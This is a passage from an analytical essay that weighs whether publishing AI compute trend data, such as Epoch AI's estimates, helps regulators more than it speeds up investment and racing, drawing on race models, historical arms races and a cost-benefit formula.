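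The leading companies are under more obvious pressure from each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

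People who favour racing often picture it as a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with numbers. If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state should then race whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Published figures on a rival's compute would therefore make no difference to a state's decision to race.

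Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers are wrong, because racing also raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner. If that risk is large enough, a state does best to hold back when its rival does, so its decision depends on what it believes about the rival. Published compute figures can then push it toward racing or toward restraint. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race becomes widely accepted, even if it isn't racing now.

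### What knowing a rival's position does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

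and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and seeing another team do so is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by reducing its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gives up if

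s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

If the lead (Δ) is smaller than the enmity (e), the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest at which the runner-up won't try to overtake it. Otherwise, it chooses full safety. With enmity at its maximum, a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams gamble and strong ones take care. If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

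| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is never riskier than the alternatives, which is why Armstrong and colleagues write of a "curse of too much information." But closing Epoch's database would not create that ignorance, because companies would still know their own compute. The effect of publication is closer to the difference between the last two columns. Publication makes a disaster more likely when the teams are bitter enemies and capability counts for a lot, and less likely when they are less hostile and corner-cutting counts for more.

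Research on how performance rises with compute is the one part of trend research that comes close to ending the protective kind of ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues explained in 2013 that AI groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capability. This research helps a group forecast what it can build with its chips. The leading developers run those experiments themselves, as Meta did for Llama 3, so they would have learned this without Epoch, but a government thinking about joining the race might not have.

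### How much a small lead is worth

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, even if its advantage is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The chance of winning in their model rises smoothly with a state's lead in performance, and a number m, which they call decisiveness, determines how steeply:

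chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

With m at 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning. With m at 40, the same lead gives 98%.

When both sides' capabilities are published, rivals who discover they are far apart relax, while rivals who discover they are close cut corners on safety. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful and publication reduces the overall risk. If small leads decide the race, close rivals abandon safety and publication increases the risk. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, which has high enmity, the switch comes at an m of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

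Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and when states think progress will be fast and predictable. Both conditions fit today's frontier models well, which supports the racing objection. In the model, however, only one side wins, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the rest. If the runner-up can catch up a few months later and do nearly as well, it has less reason to risk everything on coming first.

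A clear lead sometimes makes a race less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies. In the model, a state that is behind holds back unless it catches up, provided that it is weak or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. These models may also leave out some of a losing state's options.

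*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. A laggard that concludes from published compute figures that it can't win could therefore become more careful with its own AI but more dangerous in other ways. These lessons are the facilitators' impressions of their own game, so they are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would.

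### Watching whether a rival stops

Real companies can watch each other and change their minds. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that ends all profits, and stopping ends the additional risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that the race has a natural limit. If another year of development would raise a firm's profits by 15% while its rival stood still, the firm carries on when the yearly risk of disaster is 10% but stops once it exceeds 15%.

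If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier never passes that limit, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. If they learn of each other's decisions slowly, a firm that stops could be left behind for a long time, and both may race until a disaster occurs. With fast but imperfect monitoring, the firms overshoot the limit but do stop, and the overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the average delay.

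Public compute estimates are slow by this standard. They usually appear after a model comes out, and almost none of the past year's leading models has an estimate. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a company that learns six months late that its rival has stopped will have scaled up 2.2-fold by then. Satellite images arrive sooner but can't show what the chips are doing, so detailed disclosure by the companies would suit this purpose much better.

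The effect of better information also depends on trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. The race always ends in disaster if trust is low, and the firms almost always stop if it is high. In between, a small increase in transparency can do harm. A firm that expects to find out fairly soon whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops early. Much faster detection solves this problem. An outside group that made rivals' behaviour a little easier to see could therefore do more harm than one that published nothing, at least for a while.

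*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) also lets firms pause development and restart it. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and danger arises only when AI capability gets ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by letting capability grow no faster than safety. Suppose full-speed development would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half that speed. Pacing would lower annual profit growth by 10 percentage points, so both firms would do better to pace themselves if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 10% a year.

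Pacing still requires each firm to resist getting ahead in secret. In an extension of the model, rivals can't see a firm's progress until it deploys the result. The longer the delay between progress and deployment, the bigger the lead a firm that cheats can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about companies' internal systems is important. Compute data could help by revealing large training runs before release, but a database that consists mostly of released models doesn't shorten the delay.

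Knowing each competitor's position in the race can also make a formal agreement easier to reach. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing deal to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The firms promise in advance that whoever wins will give part of any enormous profits to good causes, so losing is less bad and each firm has less reason to skimp on safety.

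Suppose enmity is at its maximum, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and the winner must give half its profits to causes that the firms value 80% as much as keeping the money. The deal reduces effective enmity from 1 to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. This raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.54 and lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 46%. Bova and colleagues found that firms would often accept a wider range of such deals after learning each other's capabilities than before.

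### When a warning makes a rival speed up

In Ding's model, a laboratory has found evidence of a dangerous ability in its own AI. If it publishes a warning, others can fix the weakness that the AI could exploit. But advanced projects find such evidence more often, so a rival may read the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and make its next investment sooner. The rival gains from investing sooner only if the chance that the laboratory is ahead exceeds a threshold, u, which is higher when speeding up is more expensive or more dangerous.

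Let q be the chance that a laboratory with such a finding is ahead. If q is no higher than u, the rival keeps to its planned pace. If q is higher, the rival speeds up with probability b / b† (or always, if b is larger than b†), where b is the laboratory's benefit from reporting and

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

K_H is what an advanced laboratory loses when a rival pursues it, and K_L is what a less advanced one loses. Take q = 0.6, u = 0.4, losses of 2 and 1, and a reporting benefit of 1:

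b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8

The chance of pursuit is then 1 / 2.8, or about 36%.

The rival doesn't pursue every time because the laboratories react to what it does. If it never sped up, advanced and less advanced laboratories would publish warnings equally often. A sender would be ahead 60% of the time, and pursuit would pay. If the rival sped up at least half the time, an advanced laboratory would expect to lose as much as it gained and would keep quiet. Warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, which aren't worth pursuing. At 36%, enough advanced laboratories stay silent that a sender is ahead exactly 40% of the time, and the rival has no preference between speeding up and keeping its pace. (With a reporting benefit this small, the model also has an equilibrium in which nobody publishes a warning at all.)

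When an outside group publishes regardless of what the laboratories want, they can't choose to stay silent. This is closer to a benchmark in Ding's paper in which laboratories must publish every finding. The rival then knows that an advanced laboratory can't have held anything back, so the chance that it is looking at one stays at 60%. That is above the 40% threshold for speeding up, so the rival speeds up after every report. With the same numbers but voluntary publication, the chance that it speeds up after a report is 36%.

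Ding wrote about safety warnings, however, and a compute estimate is more direct evidence of progress than a warning. With a perfectly accurate estimate, the rival would know which laboratories were ahead, and would pursue those and ignore the rest. In the example, the rival would speed up 60% of the time, more than after voluntary warnings but less than under mandatory publication. Real estimates are much less accurate, so the true effect would probably lie somewhere in between. A warning also discourages pursuit by proving that the next step is dangerous, which a compute estimate does not do.

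More importantly, a compute estimate doesn't help anyone repair a weakness. In one of Ding's examples, a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders can act on it, while a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. The warning makes everyone safer as long as the chance that the rival speeds up stays below 75%. The benefit of a compute estimate would have to come from better policy, and governments take years to act on such figures.

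Ding also shows that a laboratory's decision to warn can itself be reassuring. If the laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when it expects the warning to do more good than harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to a research group that can earn grants and a reputation by publishing and loses nothing when one AI company catches up with another. Such a group's decision to publish is no evidence that publication is safe, so the group has to judge the effect on rivals deliberately, which Epoch's policy of neutrality doesn't require it to do.

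All of this applies only if the rival can still catch up. Ding notes that news of a lead out of reach would discourage the rival from investing. A published gap of ten to one may discourage a Chinese company cut off from the best chips. For two American companies a few months apart, the model predicts that the one behind will pursue the leader. But Ding's thresholds are illustrations, and nobody has estimated q or u for real companies.

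### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race for money. Paired participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

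The experiment didn't confirm Fernández Domingos and Han's hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict the choices either. They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions made by 338 people, and the most robust was imitation. In their fullest statistical model, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round.

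Position in the race also mattered, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first move.

These findings fit the claim that a rival who learns it is behind takes less care. But the experiment varied the risk and not what players could see, so it can't show that hiding the score would have made players safer. The stronger pattern was that players copied the risks they saw their opponent take, and a compute figure shows how much a company is building but very little about how careful it is. If anything, the result suggests that publishing evidence of good safety practice would help, since players were also more likely to switch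 to Safe after their opponent had chosen it.

### How secrecy feeds races

Without figures, governments have to guess how far along their rivals are, and a frightened government tends to overestimate. Fear of a German atomic bomb was one of the main reasons for the Manhattan Project. In 1947, *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to develop one.

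The Cold War "missile gap" is the standard case. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might have held back if Soviet leaders had proved that they were far ahead. The Soviet Union had no such lead, and an accurate count would have removed the American fear of being behind.

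In 2025, a Huawei executive made a claim much like Khrushchev's boast, saying that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome American restrictions. This time, an official in Washington can compare the claim with public estimates of Huawei's memory supply and output, which put the company far behind. Compute is one of the few parts of AI that outsiders can count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is stronger, and each may go into a crisis expecting to win.

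Secrecy has prevented races too, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and kept the programme hidden, and no rival started a race in response. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly in October 1957. The United States had let its own programme drift, but now made it a priority and put a satellite into orbit four months later. The two rivals were close, and the United States could catch up. The models predict that public information speeds up a race under these conditions.

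AI companies would find it harder to hide than South Africa did, because a gigawatt data centre is visible from space and its owners usually announce it to investors. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' games, players routinely stole each other's models and technical secrets. If competitors can learn what they need by spying, withholding the figures from the public mostly leaves legislators and smaller states uninformed.

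The missile gap also shows that accurate information may do little to slow a race once it is under way. The United States learned in 1961 that it had ten times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, but it kept building and had more than a thousand by 1965.

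## Weighing governance value against faster investment

The defence of publishing compute trends ends with the premise that any acceleration costs less than the governance gains. Nobody has measured either amount, but it is possible to write down the numbers that would decide the matter. Publication does more good than harm if

p × V > d × c

The research's value to governance depends on p, the chance that it improved an official decision, and V, how much that decision matters. The harm from faster investment depends on d, the number of days sooner that more powerful AI arrives because of the research, and c, the harm from losing one day.

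Both p and d measure counterfactual effects. If the EU would have chosen 10^25 FLOP without Epoch AI's database, p is zero for that decision, even if officials often cited the data. If the research could have improved several decisions, the left side is the sum of p × V over those decisions. Decisions that the research made worse, such as a government's choice to join a race, are negative terms in the sum.

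Comparing the two sides also requires a common unit, such as the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a better rule would reduce that risk by 0.1 percentage points and an extra year of preparation would reduce it by 1 percentage point. The rule would then be worth a tenth of a year of preparation, or about 37 days. If there is a 10% chance that the research led to the rule, its expected governance value is 3.7 days, and publishing it was worthwhile if it brought AI forward by less than that.

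### Why governance value is harder to measure

To estimate d, an analyst can start from known totals. Large companies report their capital spending every quarter, and outsiders can estimate how fast the world's AI compute is growing. The analyst still has to guess how much of that spending and growth the research caused, but the totals make some guesses clearly implausible.

Nothing similar exists for p. The EU wrote only one AI Act, so there is no way to compare drafters who had Epoch's data with drafters who didn't. Officials rarely record what they would have chosen without a particular source, and they may not know.

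V is even harder to estimate, because the disasters a safety rule prevents can't be observed. It also depends on what happens after the decision. A well-placed threshold has little value if the regulator has too few staff to evaluate the models above it.

Paul Christiano, who in 2023 ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent of the evaluation team that became METR, made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about what language models can do were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from acceleration. He reasoned that people who build AI already have a good idea of what it can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. He also argued that developers were already spending so heavily that a few more enthusiasts would add little, while governments respond more to clear evidence and consensus.

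He was writing about test results, and the ratio could be different for compute. A regulator who learns that a model can write working malware has a reason to act, while training compute of 10^26 FLOP is only an indirect sign of danger. The harm is probably smaller too, since nobody can learn a technique from a compute total.

One reader who commented on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* proposed first asking what people would have done without the information. By this standard, repeating a figure that a company has already announced has almost no spillover into investment, while a new estimate of an undisclosed training run could have some.

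Ajeya Cotra faced a similar decision as a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy in 2023, when she wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought its benefits outweighed that. To check that informed colleagues didn't want to stop her, she asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on AI risk. According to Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023), 25 of the 30 who replied were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

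The result carries some weight because many of these people consider acceleration dangerous. But Cotra chose whom to ask, more than a third of them didn't reply, and the question was again about what models can do.

Some respondents questioned particular terms in the formula. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought V might be small, because he saw no workable plan for responding to news that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was more concerned about d. He thought a grant for a $5 million training run on game environments would be bad, but that runs costing less than $1 million were probably fine.

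Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, supported the grants but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. The formula leaves out other uses of the same time or money. Publishing compute data could be better than doing nothing and still be a worse use of a donor's money than, say, hiring evaluators.

### How far extra spending moves AI forward

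The four largest cloud companies' combined capital spending was just over $200 billion in 2024 and on track to approach $700 billion in 2026, according to *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026). By October, the 2026 plans Fortune reported for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled as much as $740 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

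Suppose that trend research permanently raised the world's AI compute by a share s. If s is 1%, there is always 1% more compute than there would have been, so compute reaches any given level a little earlier. The trend moves forward by the time that compute normally takes to grow by a factor of 1 + s:

ln(1 + s) / ln(3.3) years

The last column below uses the earlier illustration, in which a better rule is worth about 37 days.

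| Permanent rise in compute | Same share of $740 billion | Trend moves forward by | Chance of a better rule needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.74 billion | 0.3 days | 0.8% |
| 1% | $7.4 billion | 3 days | 8% |
| 10% | $74 billion | 29 days | 80% |

By comparison, the imaginary pension fund that invested $100 million after reading Epoch's growth estimate would bring the trend forward by about an hour. This assumes that it kept contributing the same share as budgets grew.

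Nobody knows the value of s. An effect of 10% is hard to believe, because about $74 billion of this year's spending would have to depend on published trends, and the companies spending it have better data of their own. An effect of 0.1% is much easier to believe, and research would then need less than a 1% chance of producing the better rule.

#### What could make the effect larger or smaller

The calculation assumes a permanent effect. If investors spend an extra 1% in 2026 and nothing extra afterwards, the world has about 0.7% more compute at the end of that year, since chips bought that year make up about 70% of the total. By the end of 2028 the gain is below 0.1%, equal to about five hours of growth, because later purchases are much larger.

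The estimate could be far too low if early research changed beliefs when budgets were small. $740 million is 0.1% of the 2026 plans but would have been nearly 0.4% of the 2024 total. Early spending can also lead to more spending if it produces a model that attracts customers and new investors. If the research made compute grow 1% more every year, the shift would increase by three days each year, to 12 days after four years. But Epoch's lower growth estimate in 2022 may have reduced some investors' enthusiasm.

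Faster progress now can also mean slower progress later. Christiano guessed that bringing AI forward by a day through better software agents would delay later progress by half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth at least twice as much once AI was very powerful. If it were worth exactly twice as much, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now.

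But he expected the opposite for hardware, where more and better chips now would also speed up later progress. Trend research might therefore do little lasting harm if it leads companies to buy existing chips sooner, but it could accelerate AI for years if it persuades a manufacturer to build another factory.

Shortages limit the effect in the short run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. When manufacturers have sold everything they can make, another billion dollars of demand mostly raises prices until they add capacity.

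Investors' beliefs matter more if money is the scarce resource. In an article about a panel of executives from three cloud companies, The Information describes capital as the emerging bottleneck. A June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed capital spending at five large technology companies on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If that happened, the companies would need to draw on their reserves or raise more outside money.

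Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) instead concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It describes nearly $50 billion of debt for a build-out that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to Google chips that Anthropic leases, with the chips as collateral. Broadcom, which profits from the chips' sale, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion had no such protection and required 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

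Lenders with Broadcom's promise have little need for a chart of AI progress. Published trends could matter more to the lenders without it, who supplied only 13% of the money for the chips. But a neutral report that financing is available may reassure the next group of lenders, so this may also be an example of spillover.

The estimate changes only modestly with the choice of growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total settled at that rate, a 1% increase would be worth four days instead of three. But if better algorithms triple what each unit of compute can do every year, as BOND's charts suggest, effective compute grows almost tenfold a year and a 1% increase is worth only 1.6 days.

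### Whether a day of acceleration is a cost

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, would give c a negative value. He expects faster AI to bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and he sees no predictable long-term harm great enough to outweigh them. Jaime Sevilla, who also supports faster development on balance, worries more about AI concentrating power and gradually disempowering people than about a violent AI takeover.

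If they are right, spillover is a benefit, and the research can be worth publishing even if it improves no decisions. But the same belief also changes V, because someone who wants faster AI will see less value in a threshold or an export control that slows it down, and may consider some of these rules harmful. To them, the best official use of trend data might be to narrow the rules, as Erben and colleagues proposed by recommending a threshold ten times higher.

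#### Counting people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Without it, about 170,000 people die every day. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, considers only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, that would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

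(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

When safety research lowers the risk over time, Bostrom's model often recommends waiting, usually for a few years at most. In many cases the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Under that plan, early acceleration helps, but someone has to recognise when to pause. Trend research could help with both the acceleration and the timing of the pause.

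His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 0.0021% of the about 8.2 billion people alive. If a year of preparation reduces the risk of everyone dying by 1 percentage point, as in the earlier illustration, a day reduces it by 0.0027 points. Waiting a day would then save slightly more lives in expectation than it lost, even if superintelligence could have prevented all of those deaths. If a year of preparation reduced the risk by only half a point, acceleration would save more lives than waiting.

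Life expectancy is a questionable measure for this choice. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence arrives. One critic pointed out that, on that reading, the same arithmetic would justify killing almost 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, so they evidently care about more than life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

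#### Counting future generations

Bostrom's paper leaves future generations for later work, but Bostrom (2003) included them and reached a very different result. He calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By that calculation, an increase in risk of less than one in 100 billion would cancel the benefit of reaching a good future three days sooner.

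Some people who favour speed reject this use of the argument. They argue that if AI replaced humanity, civilisation would continue and might contain just as much wellbeing, whereas an asteroid would end it. Their opponents answer that AI systems would probably not care about what humans value, so there is no reason to expect an AI civilisation to be as good.

Giving future generations enormous weight raises the value of a better rule as much as the harm of losing a day of preparation, so it doesn't settle whether to publish. In the illustration, research that brings AI forward by three days still needs an 8% chance of producing the rule to justify publication. The decision depends much more on the value of a day of preparation relative to that of a better rule. The next table keeps the rule's value at a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk and the acceleration at three days.

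| View | Net cost of a lost day, in percentage points of risk | Chance of a better rule needed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI is good on balance | below zero | none |
| Only people alive now count, and success would end all 170,000 daily deaths | 0.0007 | 2% |
| Future generations count most, and a year of preparation cuts the risk by 1 point | 0.0027 | 8% |
| Future generations count most, and a year of preparation cuts the risk by 10 points | 0.027 | 83% |

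Someone who wants a long pause probably holds a view like the last one. They could still support publishing the figures if publication made the pause more likely, since V would then be far larger than in the table. Soares's doubt matters most here, because if governments won't act on the evidence, publication's only effect is the lost time.

### Which figures help regulators more than investors

The kinds of figures in trend research differ in how useful they are for governance relative to how much they speed up investment, and they differ more than the debate about Epoch as a whole suggests. The ratings below are judgements based on who could act on each kind of figure and what they would know without it.

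| Publication | Main use to officials | Main use to investors and rivals | Governance use relative to spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of models above a threshold | Choosing thresholds and planning staff | Very little | Highest |
| Aggregate growth rates | Judging how soon a rule will be out of date | Deciding whether the boom will last | High |
| Data-centre maps | Planning grids and checking export controls | Tracking competitors' construction | Medium, higher for secretive countries |
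| Compute by company | Finding the frontier and monitoring a slowdown | Valuing companies and matching rivals' budgets | Medium |
| Analyses of bottlenecks | Choosing what to control and forecasting growth | Deciding what to buy early | Low to medium |
| Advice on efficient scaling | Understanding how far compute predicts capability | Building better models with the same chips | Lowest |

Epoch AI presents its projections of model counts as relevant to compute-based regulation, and it's hard to think of a better use for them. An investor can't value a company by knowing that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. A growth rate is more useful to investors, but they can't tell from it which company to back or which component to buy.

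Compute figures for individual companies can inform both investment and governance. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at just under $10 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A fund valuing Anthropic would want that estimate, and so would a competitor setting its own budget. A regulator with legal powers can ask Anthropic for the true amount, so the public estimate is more useful to governments without those powers and to companies checking each other's compliance with an agreement to slow down.

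Maps of data centres help both groups, but how much depends on the site. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it names the owners and users of the sites that held the record. American companies usually announce such projects, so a rival learns less from an American entry than from one for an unannounced site. An estimate for a Chinese site such as Huawei's Horinger gives the US government information it can't demand from the owner, but Huawei learns almost nothing new about itself.

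Bottleneck research is the hardest kind to judge. An export-control official who knows that chipmakers are short of memory also knows where a restriction would have the greatest effect. A memory manufacturer's shareholder can profit from the same finding, and an AI company can use it to order early. A Stanford course page that uses Epoch's estimates says the gap between supply and demand shows "where economic pressure (and profit) concentrates." The first orders based on such a finding may only move chips from one buyer to another, but new factories would relieve the shortage and speed up the whole field.

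Advice on how to scale models efficiently gives regulators the least value relative to its risk. A study of how to choose a model's size for a given amount of compute helps regulators understand why two models with equal training compute can differ, but regulators rarely need the details. Developers can use those details immediately, although the largest developers have run their own experiments.

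### What it would cost regulators to publish less

A research group can also reduce spillover by changing how it releases a figure. The change is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the governance value lost.

Suppose a study of bottlenecks has an expected governance value of two days and would bring AI forward by three days. Publishing it immediately would do more harm than good. If waiting six months would reduce the governance value to one and a half days and the acceleration to one day, the study would be worth publishing then.

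#### Delay

Delaying publication works well for figures that lose their commercial value quickly. In March 2026, Epoch published its finding on the 2025 packaging and memory shortages, too late for anyone to order ahead of them. An official could still learn from it that memory was a useful thing to control.

Delaying publication does much less to hide a growth rate than to hide a current figure, because the rate is usually about the same a year later. A legislature that knows the rate can also project an old figure forward, and laws take years to write, so a six-month delay would do little harm to lawmaking. It would harm export enforcement more. If the largest data centre doubles its capacity every seven months, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of more than three, and smugglers may have moved their servers long before inspectors read about them.

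Some AI safety researchers follow a different rule for new technical ideas. They keep an idea private until someone else publishes it, then discuss it freely, because they expect any correct idea that developers need to come out anyway. A compute research group could apply this rule to advice on efficient scaling, and regulators would lose almost nothing. The rule makes little sense for counts of models, which perhaps nobody else would publish.

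#### Aggregation

A research group could publish compute totals by country and the number of models in each tenfold range of compute, but no figures for individual companies. This would give officials most of what they need to choose a fixed compute threshold, without giving investors the figures that help them choose between companies.

The main drawback of publishing only totals is that outsiders couldn't check them or use the records for a new purpose. Kumar and Manning needed 296 individual entries to forecast the number of models above each threshold. With only totals, they would have had to ask Epoch for the records or trust it to make the forecast. A frontier-relative threshold would also require publishing at least the size of the largest run, and competitors could probably guess whose it was even if it were unnamed.

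#### Restricted access

A group could give detailed figures only to governments and approved researchers. Regulators with access could do their own analysis about as well as they could with public figures, but they would find it harder to justify a rule in public with figures that companies and courts couldn't examine. Journalists, opposition legislators and small governments would lose the most unless the group approved them too.

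Restriction would also protect less than it seems to, because Epoch builds many of its estimates from satellite images, permits and company reports, which a hedge fund can collect for itself. Restriction makes more sense for material that outsiders can't reconstruct, such as internal figures that a company shares with an evaluator. It would make little sense to restrict a dataset for safety and then sell investors private advice based on it.

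#### Refusing investor clients

If Epoch refused to work for investors, regulators would lose almost nothing directly, because donors fund most of its work and the public datasets would stay as they are. Officials could also trust its estimates of chip demand more if no hedge fund had paid the people who made them. Epoch says that contact with people who make large decisions about AI helps it choose its questions. It would lose some of that contact, but officials could suggest questions too.

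If Epoch turned a fund away, it would also reduce spillover only slightly, because the fund could still download the charts and hire another adviser. The reduction would probably be largest for private work on bottlenecks or scaling. Epoch could refuse those projects and still accept an investor's money for a public count of models, which would help regulators more than the investor.
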